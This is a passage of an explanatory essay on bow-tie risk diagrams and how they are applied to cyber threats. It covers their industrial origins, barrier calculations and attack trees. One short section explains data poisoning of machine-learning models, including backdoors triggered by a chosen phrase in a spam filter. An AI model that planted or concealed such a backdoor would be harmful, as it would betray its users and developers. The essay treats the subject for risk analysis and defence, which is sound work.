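# The bow-tie risk model applied to cyber threats: causes, central events and consequences

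## The parts of a bow-tie diagram and where it came from

A bow-tie is a risk diagram that leads from several causes on the left, through one event in the middle, to several consequences on the right. The lines meet at the event and fan out after it, forming the shape of a bow tie. Controls along the lines are meant to prevent the event or limit its harm. Chemical and oil companies developed the diagram for leaks, fires and explosions. Aviation, mining and healthcare adopted it later, and security analysts now use it for attacks on computer systems.

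### One break-in, part by part

A bookkeeper at a small firm uses the same password for office email and an online shop. Thieves copy the shop's customer list. One of them tries the password on the firm's email system, gets in, reads two years of messages and posts the embarrassing ones online.

The *hazard* here is the mailbox of confidential letters. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American engineering body, produced the main industry handbook, *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), with Britain's Energy Institute. Its glossary defines a hazard as any operation, activity or material that could cause harm. A hazard in this sense is usually something its owner wants. A refinery needs flammable liquid and a firm needs its letters, so the problem is keeping control of them.

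The *cause* is the stolen password. Other causes, such as a flaw in the mail software or an unlocked phone left in a taxi, could lead to the same central event. Process-safety engineers call a cause a threat. People in cyber security use the word loosely, but the Top Level Cyber Threat Clusters (TLCTC), a framework by Bernhard Kreinz, uses it only for causes.

The *central event* is the moment the firm loses control of the mailbox, when the stranger's login succeeds. Process safety engineers call this the top event. The leak that follows is a *consequence*, and the same login could have led to others, such as an invoice with altered bank details or a deleted archive.

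Even when little time passes between losing control and suffering harm, events in that interval can make the harm worse. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and Steiner (2014), in *Bow-tie analysis of a fatal underground coal mine collision*, examined a death at a Queensland colliery in 2007. The driver of a shuttle car, which carries coal away from the cutting machine, pulled out and pinned the machine's operator against the tunnel wall. According to the pathologist, the man was not yet seriously hurt. The driver then tried to free him. On these cars the steering works backwards when the driver faces the coal, and the driver, inexperienced and in a panic, probably turned the wheel the wrong way and crushed him. The researchers chose the driver's lack of awareness that pulling out would endanger anyone as the central event. The steering therefore belongs on the right of the diagram, among the factors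 that made the outcome worse. Another analyst might have chosen the first contact with the wall as the central event, which would have moved some controls to the other side of the diagram.

A *preventive barrier* stands between a cause and the central event. For the firm, it could be a second login step in which the bookkeeper approves each new login on a phone. A *mitigating barrier* stands between the central event and a consequence, such as an alarm that detects a login from an unfamiliar country and closes the session. CCPS requires both kinds to be effective, independent and open to audit. A preventive barrier must be able to stop the sequence completely on its own, while a mitigating barrier need only reduce the harm. An active barrier must also detect a problem, decide what to do and act. A poster about good passwords does not qualify as a preventive barrier because it cannot stop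 a login. Two barriers that depend on the bookkeeper's phone are not independent, because both can fail if the thief has the phone.

Barriers also wear out. A bookkeeper who gets twenty login prompts a day will start approving them without looking. CCPS calls this a *degradation factor* (older texts use "escalation factor" or "barrier decay") and calls the remedy a degradation control. Here the control might be a prompt that makes the bookkeeper type in a number from the login screen.

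The same parts describe an offshore pipe. *Optimising hazard management by workforce engagement and supervision* (Trbojevic, 2008), a consultant's report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, bases most of its definitions on that example.

| Part | Offshore pipe (Trbojevic) | Office mail |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Oil or gas under pressure | Confidential letters in a mailbox |
| Cause | Corrosion | Stolen password |
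| Preventive barrier | Corrosion protection | Approval of each login by phone |
| Central event | Leak from the pipe | Stranger inside the mailbox |
| Mitigating barrier | Emergency valve that limits how much can escape | Alarm that closes unfamiliar sessions |
| Consequence | Fire, deaths, damage | Published letters |
| Weakening factor | A valve that begins to leak with age | The habit of approving every prompt |

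Trbojevic's account of a crane accident shows how much depends on that last row. A platform had extended its landing area for loads, and the crane driver could not see the new part, so the designers fitted a camera to the crane. On the day of the accident the camera was out of order and the spare part had not arrived. Two rules applied instead. A banksman, who guides the driver by signals, had to be present at every lift, and no more than two people could be on the landing area. The banksman told the driver that two people were working there, out of sight, and then left to answer a call. Two workers from another company walked into the part that the driver could see. The driver took them for the two the banksman had mentioned, made the lift, and dropped the load on the two hidden workers, killing one. In the bow-tie, the banksman is the preventive barrier and the permit system that limits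 numbers is the mitigating one. Both existed on paper, but the platform had no way to stop the lift when the banksman walked away or to check that people were keeping to the permits.

Trbojevic also complained that bow-ties in practice tended to include many "barriers", most of which were procedures and notices that would do nothing once a cause had begun to act. This gave a false impression of safety. CCPS gave much the same warning ten years later, so the problem had evidently persisted.

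### Origins in process safety

Nearly every history of the bow-tie repeats the claim that it first appeared in the 1979 notes for a hazard-analysis course that the British chemical company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) presented at the University of Queensland. Pilkington's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* gives roughly this account, while *Bow Ties in Risk Management* says the notes came from a lecture at the university.

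The attribution to the University of Queensland is probably mistaken. *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, Mark Latham's 2017 history for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gathers recollections from his former ICI colleagues. James Hawksley, later ICI's group adviser on process safety, remembered David Gill of the company's Mond Division presenting the bow-tie at a two-week course in 1975. A year earlier, an explosion at Flixborough in England had killed 28 people and prompted work on accident analysis across ICI. Gill's internal paper went into the 1979 version of the course notes, which staff at the University of Queensland received only in 2007. The 1975 date is plausible, but 1979 is safer to give because it rests on a document rather than one engineer's memory after 42 years.

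*Bow-tie diagram*, a copy of an old Wikipedia article, gives a rival account of the diagram's origin. Its first-person writer, apparently the Australian safety lecturer Derek Viner, claims to have invented the diagram in 1979 or 1980 while trying to explain accidents to a blank-faced class at Ballarat College of Advanced Education in Victoria. In this account, the lecturer drew a fall as a small circle, with slips and trips on its left and the possible outcomes on its right, and someone remarked that it looked like a bow-tie. Students from ICI's Melbourne office were in the room, and the writer presumes that they took the diagram back to the company without giving credit.

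The dates make this unlikely, at least as an explanation of ICI's version, because Gill's paper was in the British course notes by 1979. Ideas were also travelling from Britain to Australia. According to the IChemE history, Mark Tweeddale, ICI Australia's project safety manager, took the British course in 1978 and helped to turn it into a three-day version for thirty colleagues in Melbourne and Sydney the next year. Perhaps two people drew the same diagram independently. Nielsen (1971), in *The cause/consequence diagram method as a basis for quantitative accident analysis*, had already put causes and consequences into one chart at the Danish research centre Risø, and Pilkington relays a belief that bow-ties grew out of such charts and were first called "butterfly diagrams".

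Other writers date the diagram to the 1990s. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite Pitblado and Weijand for the view that it arose simultaneously in Australia and the Netherlands early in that decade. Robin Pitblado was later a principal author of the CCPS handbook, which credits ICI with the earliest mention. Swuste, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Drawings, Posters and Metaphors in Safety Science*, also list the bow-tie among the models of the 1990s. These dates fit the diagram's spread better than its invention.

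Shell did the most to spread the bow-tie. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea, and Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that the industry understood its own hazards far too little. Around the same time, according to Pilkington, Shell was funding safety research at the universities of Leiden and Manchester. That work also produced James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each barrier is a slice with holes and an accident gets through when the holes line up. It is less certain how the bow-tie reached Shell. Derek Griffiths of ICI recalled teaching the hazard course with Gill to a Shell group in Holland in 1991, and believed nobody in the room had seen the diagram before. Latham offers this only as a possible beginning of Shell's use of the diagram.

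Shell then built the diagram into software. Lidstone's *THESIS* describes a database of that name, centred on the bow-tie, in which line managers and workers recorded hazards and controls. Trbojevic calls it the first bow-tie software and adds that Shell's requirements brought it into wide use in safety cases for offshore drilling, the documents in which an operator argues that an installation is safe enough to run. By the end of the 1990s many other companies had adopted the method. A European research project, ARAMIS, examined it for sites under the EU's law on major accident hazards. Britain's aviation regulator drew up bow-ties for its "significant seven" risks, according to the CAA's *The origins and evolution of the BowTie methodology*.

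Common guidance on bow-tie diagrams came late. In 2014, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues wrote that no universally accepted terminology or method existed. The CCPS handbook tried to supply one in 2018, when the diagram was about forty years old. Its publishers classed the handbook as a "concept book", a label they reserve for techniques that are not yet standard practice or on which the industry has not agreed.

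### Fault trees, event trees and the bow-tie between them

Engineers already had a tool for each half of the diagram. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top of the page, hence the name "top event", and works down to the failures that could cause it. Gates join the levels. An AND gate requires all of its inputs to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one. In a small tree for the break-in, the stranger might enter the mailbox if (the stranger has the password AND the bookkeeper approves the login) OR (the mail software has a flaw AND the firm has not installed the repair). If two inputs are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*, the output of an AND gate has probability *pq*, and the output of an OR gate has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is close to *p* + *q* when both are small.

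An event tree starts at the event and runs forward through a series of questions, such as whether the alarm closes the session in time and, if it doesn't, whether the firm has encrypted its most sensitive letters. Each question splits the path into a branch for each answer. Each path ends in an outcome, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of the branches along it.

*Bow Ties in Risk Management* describes how to form a bow-tie diagram by rotating a fault tree a quarter-turn clockwise, so that its top points right, and joining it to an event tree at the event they share. The book also describes how the diagrams differ. A bow-tie shows no gates, but separate causes behave as if an OR gate joined them. Each barrier implies an AND gate, since something must put a demand on the barrier and the barrier must fail. An event tree includes the branches on which a barrier works, whereas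 a bow-tie shows only the lines that lead to a consequence. Event trees also include circumstances that nobody controls, such as the wind direction during a gas leak, which bow-ties leave out.

The left-hand side of a bow-tie is simpler than a fault tree, but it has no natural place for causes that do harm only in combination. Suppose the stolen password works only from inside the office. A fault tree puts the password and the thief's presence in the building under one AND gate. On a bow-tie, the analyst must either write a clumsy compound cause or redraw the office restriction as a barrier. The barrier is the better description in this case, but when two ordinary conditions coincide and neither is a failed control, the diagram will mislead readers unless someone adds a note.

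*The bowtie method* (2016), a review in the journal *Safety Science*, found two main types of bow-tie. Most quantitative bow-ties join a fault tree to an event tree, add barriers and calculate the risk. Qualitative bow-ties use simpler scenarios of cause and effect to explain the risk to an audience. The review proposed keeping both types and having people state which one they are using. This is sensible because the two can look alike, and a reader may mistake a drawing from a workshop for the result of a calculation.

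Trbojevic deliberately avoided quantification. Yes-or-no logic treats a barrier as either working or failed, and Trbojevic wanted to include barriers that had partly decayed, such as a permit system that everyone had stopped checking. A qualitative diagram can still include a rule for deciding when protection is enough. In Trbojevic's example, each cause needs at least one effective barrier if the risk is low and two if it is medium, and each consequence needs at least one in either case. The rule's strictness depends on what counts as "effective", since almost any site will pass if procedures and notices count.

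A more basic objection is that the diagram presents accidents as linear chains of events. Nancy Leveson of MIT and others argue that this misrepresents failures in complex systems, which come from interactions between parts. The CCPS handbook answers that a bow-tie assumes nothing about how accidents happen, and that an analyst may use any method, including Leveson's, to work out what belongs on it. This answer is fair but incomplete, because a diagram with a separate line for each cause makes it easy to overlook a weakness that affects several lines at once. CCPS gives the example of an underfunded maintenance department, which can degrade many barriers at the same time and would appear on the diagram, if at all, as small, unrelated notes in different places.

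### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The right side of an industrial bow-tie shows deaths, damage and pollution. Information security classifies losses by which property of the data or system is lost. *Confidentiality* means that only people with permission can access data and systems. *Integrity* means that they are correct and change only in ways their owner has allowed. *Availability* means that people can use them when they need them. If a stranger reads the firm's letters, that is a loss of confidentiality. Changing the bank details on an invoice is a loss of integrity, and deleting the archive or locking the bookkeeper out is a loss of availability. A single login by a stranger can lead to all three kinds of loss.

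Confidentiality, integrity and availability differ in how people discover a loss and what they can do about it afterwards, which affects which mitigating barriers make sense. When availability is lost, the owner of a locked mailbox notices the next morning, and a deleted archive can be restored from a backup. A published letter can't be made secret again, so a barrier for confidentiality has to act before the thief finishes copying or make the copy useless, as encryption does. For integrity, a clean backup would repair the invoice, but someone first has to notice that the invoice is wrong and then work out which backup is older than the change.

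### Training data and poisoning

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, developers collect emails that people have labeled as junk or wanted, run them through the model, and measure how far each prediction is from the label. This distance is called the loss. A training program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. Training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>) small, where *x*<sub>i</sub> is one of the *n* emails, *y*<sub>i</sub> is its label and *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the model's prediction. Training a large language model begins in much the same way, but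 the data is an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and the model predicts the next piece of each passage instead of a label. Developers then train it further on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers.

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of a model's training data to make the model misbehave. Every example adds a term to the average above, so whoever controls some of the examples has some influence over the parameters. The attacker may add examples, alter them or change their marks. A spammer with a thousand mail accounts who keeps marking junk as wanted will push the filter toward letting junk through. A subtler attacker may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the filter might work normally except that it lets through any letter with a certain odd phrase. Poisoning puts the fault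 in the model's parameters, unlike a cleverly written letter that fools a finished model. Copies of the model therefore also have the fault until the developers retrain or repair them.

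## Adapting the bow-tie to deliberate attacks

Unlike corrosion, a spammer who poisons a filter or a thief who tries a stolen password chooses where to act and can try another way in if the first fails. This makes deliberate attacks harder to represent in a bow-tie. The people who first brought the diagram into cyber security mostly put off dealing with this difficulty. Their more immediate aim was to get plant engineers and computer specialists to look at the same diagram.

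### The first cyber bow-ties

*Visualizing Cyber Security Risks with Bow-Tie Diagrams* (Bernsmed, Frøystad and colleagues, 2018) reviewed early efforts to apply bow-ties to cyber security. A report from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, matched security terms to bow-tie terms as a first step toward winning over engineers. DNV GL, a company that certifies ships, recommended bow-ties for ships and mobile offshore units in 2016 and deliberately left out numbers. The US Coast Guard drew very general bow-ties for marine transport, with hacktivists, technical errors and insiders as causes.

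One of these early diagrams appears in *How to be prepared for cyber attacks* by CGE Risk Management Solutions, a company that sold bow-tie software. It followed the WannaCry and Petya attacks of 2017, in which attackers used malicious programs to lock files around the world and demand payment. The diagram's central event is "malware penetration", and coloured flags rate the effectiveness of each barrier. The line for infected portable devices has one very effective barrier and two poor ones, so the analyst has tentatively added a fourth. The line to legal action has only one barrier, which makes that barrier critical. The example is made up, and CGE reports no results from a client.

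The same white paper is more interesting on how quickly such a diagram goes out of date. WannaCry infected more than 75,000 computers in at least 99 countries within a day, using a flaw that had been discovered, patched and exploited within two months. A firm that reviews its barriers once a year could still rate a barrier as effective months after it stopped working. CGE proposed keeping the diagram and revising it much more often.

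Bernsmed and colleagues added probabilities to the bow-tie diagram. Ships need regular updates to their electronic charts, and the central event in their example is a ship receiving incorrect updates. Each threat has a row of coloured lights showing how dangerous the likely attackers are, how often they have an opportunity, how easy the known flaws are to exploit, and how well the controls work. The assessor uses the lights to estimate each threat's probability. With two independent threats at 0.45 and 0.23, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.58 by the OR-gate formula. Multiplying this by the severity (0.7) and probability (0.2) of the worst consequence gives a risk of 0.08. The researchers use this number only to compare one unwanted event with another.

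The rule of taking the worst consequence can drop the one with the greater expected harm. In Bernsmed and colleagues' own figures, the milder consequence has a severity of 0.3 and a probability of 0.5, and the product, 0.15, is slightly larger than the 0.14 for the worst one. A more thorough assessor also ends up with a higher risk, because every added threat raises the probability. Bernsmed and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it negligible when the threats are few and their probabilities small, but a probability of 0.45 is not small.

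### Attack trees and control systems

Industrial control systems are computers that open valves and run pumps, so an attack on one can end in an explosion. Security analysts already used attack trees to plan such attacks. An attack tree resembles a fault tree drawn from the attacker's side, with the attacker's goal at the top and the basic steps at the bottom. In an example from *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025), the goal is to get someone's PIN. The attacker can steal the victim's notebook OR (intercept transactions AND find that they use weak encryption).

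Abdo, Kaouk and colleagues (2018), in *A safety/security risk analysis approach of Industrial Control Systems*, joined trees of this kind to a bow-tie. The central event is still a dangerous event at the plant, as in an ordinary safety study, and attacks are added as causes. According to *A new approach that considers cyber security within industrial risk analysis*, which describes the same method, the likelihood of a scenario is given in two parts, one for accidental failures and one for attacks, rather than as a score for each barrier. Keeping the two parts separate is sensible because a plant may have decades of records on pump failures and none on sabotage, and a single figure would make the guess about sabotage look as reliable as the data on pumps. The case study, a risk scenario in a chemical facility, shows that accidents and attacks fit on one diagram, but it does not test whether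 the likelihoods are right.

*An extensive method to analyze impacts of cyber-security on major hazards*, a later paper from INERIS (the French institute for industrial risks), argues that bow-ties drawn for accidents do not cover every attack scenario, so adding attack trees to them leaves some attacks out. Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*. They began with a hazard and operability study of a hydropower dam's spillway gate, in which a team asks what could make each of the plant's settings stray, and identified 18 deviations across five control parameters. An attacker can cause several of these at once, in combinations that the usual safeguards do not detect. For example, a safety team may reasonably ignore the chance of a gate opening by accident just as a faulty sensor reports a normal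 water level, because the two hardly ever coincide, but an intruder with access to both devices would try that combination early.

Modelling accidents and attacks together also does not settle what to do when their controls conflict. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compared fourteen ways of modelling the two, including attack-tree bow-ties, and found that none had introduced a new element for such conflicts. Its running example was a door lock, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. In bow-ties, the lock would be a barrier in the burglary diagram and part of a cause in the fire diagram, so someone who saw only one diagram would not learn of the trade-off.

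*CHASE* (Geddes and Hatch, 2019), short for Cyber Hazard and Security Evaluation, starts from the computer network. It divides a control system into zones connected by numbered links called conduits, and rates each zone by the worst consequence associated with any equipment it serves. A zone that runs a large fuel tank therefore ranks high even if its computers are ordinary. The central event is a breach of one zone. Its causes come from eleven generic threats in guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, and the analyst checks which of the guidance's countermeasures are in place and how well they work. Another bow-tie has an accident at the tank as its central event and the zone breach as one of the causes.

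Geddes and Hatch illustrated the method with the layout of Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in 2005, but warned that their example did not reproduce the site's real controls. In the example, one zone operates Tank 912 and another contains the safety system that protects it, so an intruder in either zone can endanger the tank. They rejected numerical risk estimates because attack frequencies are too hard to predict. According to Wolters Kluwer's *CHASE*, a summary of the method, analysts instead infer likelihood from vulnerability, because the attacks keep changing.

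### Scores for insurers and plant operators

Insurers need numbers to set a premium. *A quantitative bow-tie cyber risk classification and assessment framework* (2021), in the *Journal of Risk Research*, describes a method for them called QBowtie, with a data breach as the central event. Three IT security experts scored each barrier from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (extremely effective), and the researchers took the median. They divided each median by the total for its line, so that the weights on a line add up to one. They used insurance claims to find the share of incidents from each cause, which was 27% for hackers.

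The researchers assume that a fifth of each risk remains whatever a firm does, so barriers can remove at most 21.6 of that line's 27 points. A firewall has a weight of 0.20 and removes 4.3 points, while having every barrier on the line removes all 21.6. Aggravating conditions, such as a large move to cloud services, count for a third as much as barriers, so a firm with every barrier and every aggravating condition has 7.2 points added back and ends at 12.6. The method adds up the lines, treats the consequences in the same way, adds a loading for the industry and places the result on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood and severity.

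The case study was a European city hospital group with more than 15,000 employees. It did not vet new staff, monitor what they did on the system or train them to deal with hackers. It scored 0.45 for likelihood and 0.50 for severity, which gave a rating of 9. If the hospital closed those gaps, added a risk-control process and trained staff on claims and fines, the scores would fall to 0.39 and 0.42 and the rating to 6. These reductions are model outputs, and nobody counted breaches before and after. One of the experts who set the scores was also an IT manager at the hospital.

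Because the weights on a line always add up to one, the experts' scores affect only each barrier's share of the risk reduction. A firm with every listed barrier therefore removes the full 80% of the risk, even if the experts considered all of the barriers weak.

Also in 2021, the security company Dragos and the software maker OSIsoft published *Using Bow Tie Risk Modeling for Industrial Cybersecurity*, by Carlson, Michaud-Soucy and colleagues. The central event in its bow-tie is the compromise of a historian, the server that stores a plant's operating data. The five causes include unauthorised changes to the server's settings, flaws in its software and misuse of tools already installed on it. The seven consequences range from extortion to a "pivot to operations", in which the intruder moves on to the plant's controls. The paper calls destructive malware the hazard, though on a CCPS diagram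 it would be among the causes.

They score each barrier on how well it protects, detects and helps with recovery, and combine this with the burden of installing and running it, which the other methods leave out. They drew on real incidents and near misses for the diagram, but simulated the printed scores because real ones depend on the site. The example therefore does not show which defences work. In the diagram, cutting the server's communications appears as a barrier on both sides. It helps against every cause and nearly every consequence, but only briefly, because the server cannot do its job properly while cut off.

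### The barrier calculation

A plainer calculation comes from layer of protection analysis, which process-safety engineers use to check whether a plant has enough safeguards. For each cause, take the number of attempts per year and multiply it by the probability that each barrier on the line fails. The sum over all causes is the frequency of the central event:

*F* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> × *p*<sub>i1</sub> × *p*<sub>i2</sub> × …

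Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the number of attempts per year through cause *i*, and *p*<sub>i1</sub>, *p*<sub>i2</sub> and so on are the failure probabilities of its barriers. The frequency of a consequence is *F* multiplied by the failure probabilities of the mitigating barriers on the line that leads to it.

Suppose the bow-tie for the bookkeeper's firm has two causes. Thieves send phishing emails, which trick people into typing their password on a fake page, and they use exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

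| Cause | Attempts a year | Barriers and their failure probabilities | Break-ins a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 12 | Mail filter 0.2, login approval by phone 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Exploits | 4 | Prompt software repairs 0.05, monitoring software 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.34 |

A total of 0.34 break-ins a year means about one every three years. If break-ins occur at random, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e<sup>−0.34</sup>, or 29%. If the consequence is a deleted archive, and restoring it from a backup fails one time in ten, there are 0.034 serious losses a year, or about one every 29 years.

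This figure assumes that every intruder tries to delete the archive. If only a third of them do, the loss is three times rarer.

The calculation is most useful for comparing improvements. Halving the failure rate of login approval would prevent 0.12 break-ins a year, while halving the failure rate of software repairs would prevent 0.05. The firm can be quite wrong about the absolute numbers and still fund the right improvement, provided its errors are similar on both lines.

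### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.1 is correct only if login approval fails as often after the mail filter has failed as it does in general. Suppose the firm estimated 0.1 by sending its staff crude fake emails. The emails that get past the filter are better made, so the bookkeeper believes the fake page, expects a prompt and approves it. If login approval fails with probability 0.6 in these cases, the same defences allow 12 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.44 break-ins a year from phishing alone, and the total is 1.54 instead of 0.34. The firm would then expect to lose an archive once every six and a half years instead of once every 29.

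An attacker can deliberately make barriers fail together, whereas in a refinery this happens by accident. Frempong-Kore and colleagues found that seemingly independent barriers around the spillway gate could share a network that a single intruder could take over. They also describe a real case with very little defence in depth. In April 2025, pro-Russian hackers got into the controls of a dam at Lake Risevatnet in Norway through a web page with a weak password. The hackers opened the gates and released about 7.2 million litres of water over four hours before the operators regained control. The river was low and nobody was hurt.

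In 2013 Iranian hackers reached the control system of the Bowman Avenue Dam in New York State through a cellular modem and could read water levels and the status of the sluice gate. They could not have moved the gate, because workers had manually disconnected it for maintenance. The disconnection was lucky, but it illustrates the kind of barrier that still works when the network is compromised.

The bow-ties of 2019 and 2021 have the same problem. In Geddes and Hatch's Buncefield example, a breach of one zone could cause the tank to overfill and also disable the barriers meant to stop it, if they all depend on that zone. The diagram by Carlson and colleagues repeats the same four barriers, including access control and a second login step, on all five of its cause lines, so an intruder who defeats one of them weakens every line.

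A simple remedy is to look for the worst cases before calculating anything. *Cyber related process hazard analysis* describes searching existing safety studies for scenarios in which the initiating event and all the barriers are "hackable". One mechanical relief valve is enough to exclude a scenario. The search needs no probabilities, which is probably its main attraction.

Where someone does want probabilities, a Bayesian network can represent the dependence. This is a diagram of uncertain facts joined by arrows, in which the probability of each fact depends on the facts that point to it. In the firm's case, the quality of the email would point to both the mail filter and login approval. Say that a fifth of phishing emails are well made. The filter misses 80% of those and 5% of the crude ones, which is 20% overall. The bookkeeper approves the login for 72.5% of the well-made emails and 10%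 of the crude ones. The probability that both barriers fail is then

0.2 × 0.8 × 0.725 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.12,

which is the same as 0.2 × 0.6. The network has replaced an unexplained 0.6 with quantities that the firm could try to measure. It also works backward from evidence. After a break-in by phishing, the probability that the email was well made is 0.116/0.12, or 97%, so more exercises with crude emails would be a poor response. The price is more numbers to estimate, and a manager can no longer check the result by multiplying along a line.

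### Attackers who change route

Attackers, unlike corrosion, respond to defences, so the attempts per year in the formula are not fixed. Suppose the firm buys a third barrier against phishing that fails one time in ten. By the formula, break-ins from phishing drop from 0.24 to 0.024 a year, and the total drops from 0.34 to 0.124. But if the thieves switch all twelve phishing attempts to exploits, there will be sixteen exploit attempts, each with a 0.025 chance of getting through. That makes 0.40 break-ins a year, more than before the firm bought the barrier. The barrier no longer reduces total break-ins once about nine of the twelve attempts have moved.

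As Kolb and colleagues explain, an OR gate in an attack tree takes the largest of its inputs' probabilities, whereas one in a fault tree roughly adds them up. The sum suits failures that happen on their own, while the maximum suits one attacker who picks the best route. For the firm, each phishing attempt originally gets through with probability 0.02 and each exploit with probability 0.025, so the maximum is 0.025. Adding a third phishing barrier doesn't change it. On this view, the firm should strengthen its software defences first, which is the opposite of the conclusion drawn from the sum.

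Neither the sum nor the maximum is right for every attacker. CGE described WannaCry and Petya as attacks that hit numerous organisations at once and went where resistance was least. A criminal who sends the same email to a million addresses will not redesign the campaign because one firm has bought a better filter, so for that firm the frequency is nearly fixed and the sum is reasonable. Someone who wants this particular firm's letters will look for the weakest line, so the maximum is closer. Attackers also consider more than success rates. In the example, exploits work slightly more often than phishing, yet the thieves try phishing three times as often, presumably because it is cheaper. Attack trees can include cost and required skill as well as probability, but an ordinary bow-tie has no place for cost or skill.

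The objection rules out using the formula as a forecast, but the formula can still help check assumptions. An analyst can apply it twice, first with the attempts distributed as they are now and then with all of them on the weakest line. If a new barrier helps in both cases, it is a good purchase. If it helps only in the first, the firm has learned that the barrier's value depends on attackers not switching lines.

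### Attacks that loop and branch

An intruder also rarely goes straight from a cause to a loss. Carlson and colleagues describe one who takes over a user's workstation, then moves to the historian and finally to the plant's control system. If the bow-tie is centred on the historian, the workstation is a cause and the control system a consequence. If it is centred on the control system, the diagram may omit the workstation and any barrier that could have stopped the intruder there. Bernsmed and colleagues found the same limitation in their work on ships. Their bow-ties showed the range of causes and consequences well but could not easily show in detail how an attack proceeds, and the same threat often appeared in diagrams for different events.

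The usual response is to chain bow-ties, as CHASE and the Dragos method do, so that a consequence in one becomes a cause in the next. Frequencies can be passed along the chain too. If the firm has 0.34 mailbox break-ins a year and one intruder in ten gets from the mailbox into the payroll system, the payroll bow-tie starts with a cause that occurs 0.034 times a year. Branching attacks are no great problem either, since the mailbox bow-tie can lead into several others.

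Loops, where intruders can travel in both directions between connected zones, are harder to handle. Geddes and Hatch assume this two-way travel as a worst case. If outsiders cause 0.3 breaches a year in Zone 4 and 0.1 in Zone 5, and half of the intruders in either zone cross to the other, Zone 4 suffers 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 breaches a year and Zone 5 suffers 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. An analyst who feeds each bow-tie's total into the other will get 0.47 and 0.33 instead, because the calculation counts intruders returning to a zone they had already breached as new arrivals.

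Attack trees solve only part of this problem. They can show many steps between a cause and the central event, and some versions add a sequential AND gate, which requires the steps to happen in order. Other versions include defences as boxes that an attacker can attack in turn, which represents how intruders treat barriers better than a bow-tie does. But attack trees and standard Bayesian networks have no loops. A dynamic Bayesian network avoids this limitation by repeating the facts at successive moments, so that "intruder in Zone 4 on Monday" and "intruder in Zone 4 on Tuesday" are separate entries, but it soon becomes too large to draw on a whiteboard. Bernsmed and colleagues recommended keeping the bow-tie simple and referring from its boxes to attack trees or fault trees that hold the detail. This seems the best arrangement, because a bow-tie that contained everything would lose its simplicity,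 which is its one advantage over the other diagrams.

Attack trees are often unclear. Oliveira and colleagues examined what the boxes and gates in published trees stand for. In one tree about an industrial control system (SCADA), the route to "SCADA Compromised" leads through "Incorrect estimates to customers" to "Database". The top box is presumably the attacker's goal, but the next looks like an effect and the last is an object. A probability of 0.3 attached to "Database" would have no clear meaning. The gates are also ambiguous, since an AND gate may mean that two steps make up an attack, cause it or help toward a goal.

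The rule of taking the maximum at an OR gate has a similar weakness. It assumes that the attacker will choose the most likely route, but the tree does not show this assumption. Adding sequential gates and defences makes a tree more expressive but does not define what its boxes mean. Oliveira and colleagues suspect that two people would draw completely different trees for the same scenario, though they did not test this. They propose defining the boxes in terms of an explicit theory of risk, with separate places for the attacker, the weakness and the thing at risk. Their criticism also applies to bow-ties, where "hacktivists" and "technical errors" can both be listed as causes although one is a group of people and the other a kind of fault.

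### Measuring how likely an attack is

All of these diagrams need some estimate of how likely an attack is, and the data is poor. Victims leave many incidents unreported, and different victims use different labels for the ones they do report. Even the firm's figure of twelve phishing attempts depends on how it counts them. If a thief sends one email to forty employees, the firm can count that as one attempt or forty, but it has to use failure probabilities that match its choice.

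Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, tried to replace past frequencies with evidence about an organisation's present condition. In their four-part indicator, likelihood rises with exposure (how open the systems are) and motivation (how attractive the target is). It falls with traceability (how well the organisation can see what happens on its systems) and systems update (how current its software is). The researchers specified exposure, motivation and traceability in advance, and added systems update after a computer analysis of incident reports. They began with 36,030 reports, removed near-duplicates and grouped the remaining 33,412 by their wording. Four groups gave the clearest separation. Two analysts matched each group to one part of the indicator, though they disagreed at first about the group that became traceability.

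The researchers then evaluated the approach in 15 organisations. Those that adopted it had fewer incidents and detected and responded to them faster. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the indicator, because an organisation that starts collecting such data will probably also repair what it finds. The indicator is a bounded score, and the researchers do not present it as an exact probability of attack. A firm can use it to compare its position with last year's or with another firm's, but not to supply the 12 or the 4 in the barrier calculation. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public service, does estimate a probability, that of someone exploiting a particular published flaw within 30 days. It could help with the exploit line of the firm's bow-tie, though the firm would still have to judge how many of those attacks it will face.

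## How TLCTC defines threats by their causes

Incident data is poor partly because people name the same attack differently. Suppose a criminal emails a firm's bookkeeper a malicious attachment, uses it to steal a password, copies the customer list and locks the firm's files. The IT contractor records phishing, the insurer records ransomware and the data-protection regulator records a data breach. All three are right, but anyone who pools their records will either count one attack three times or give up on comparing them.

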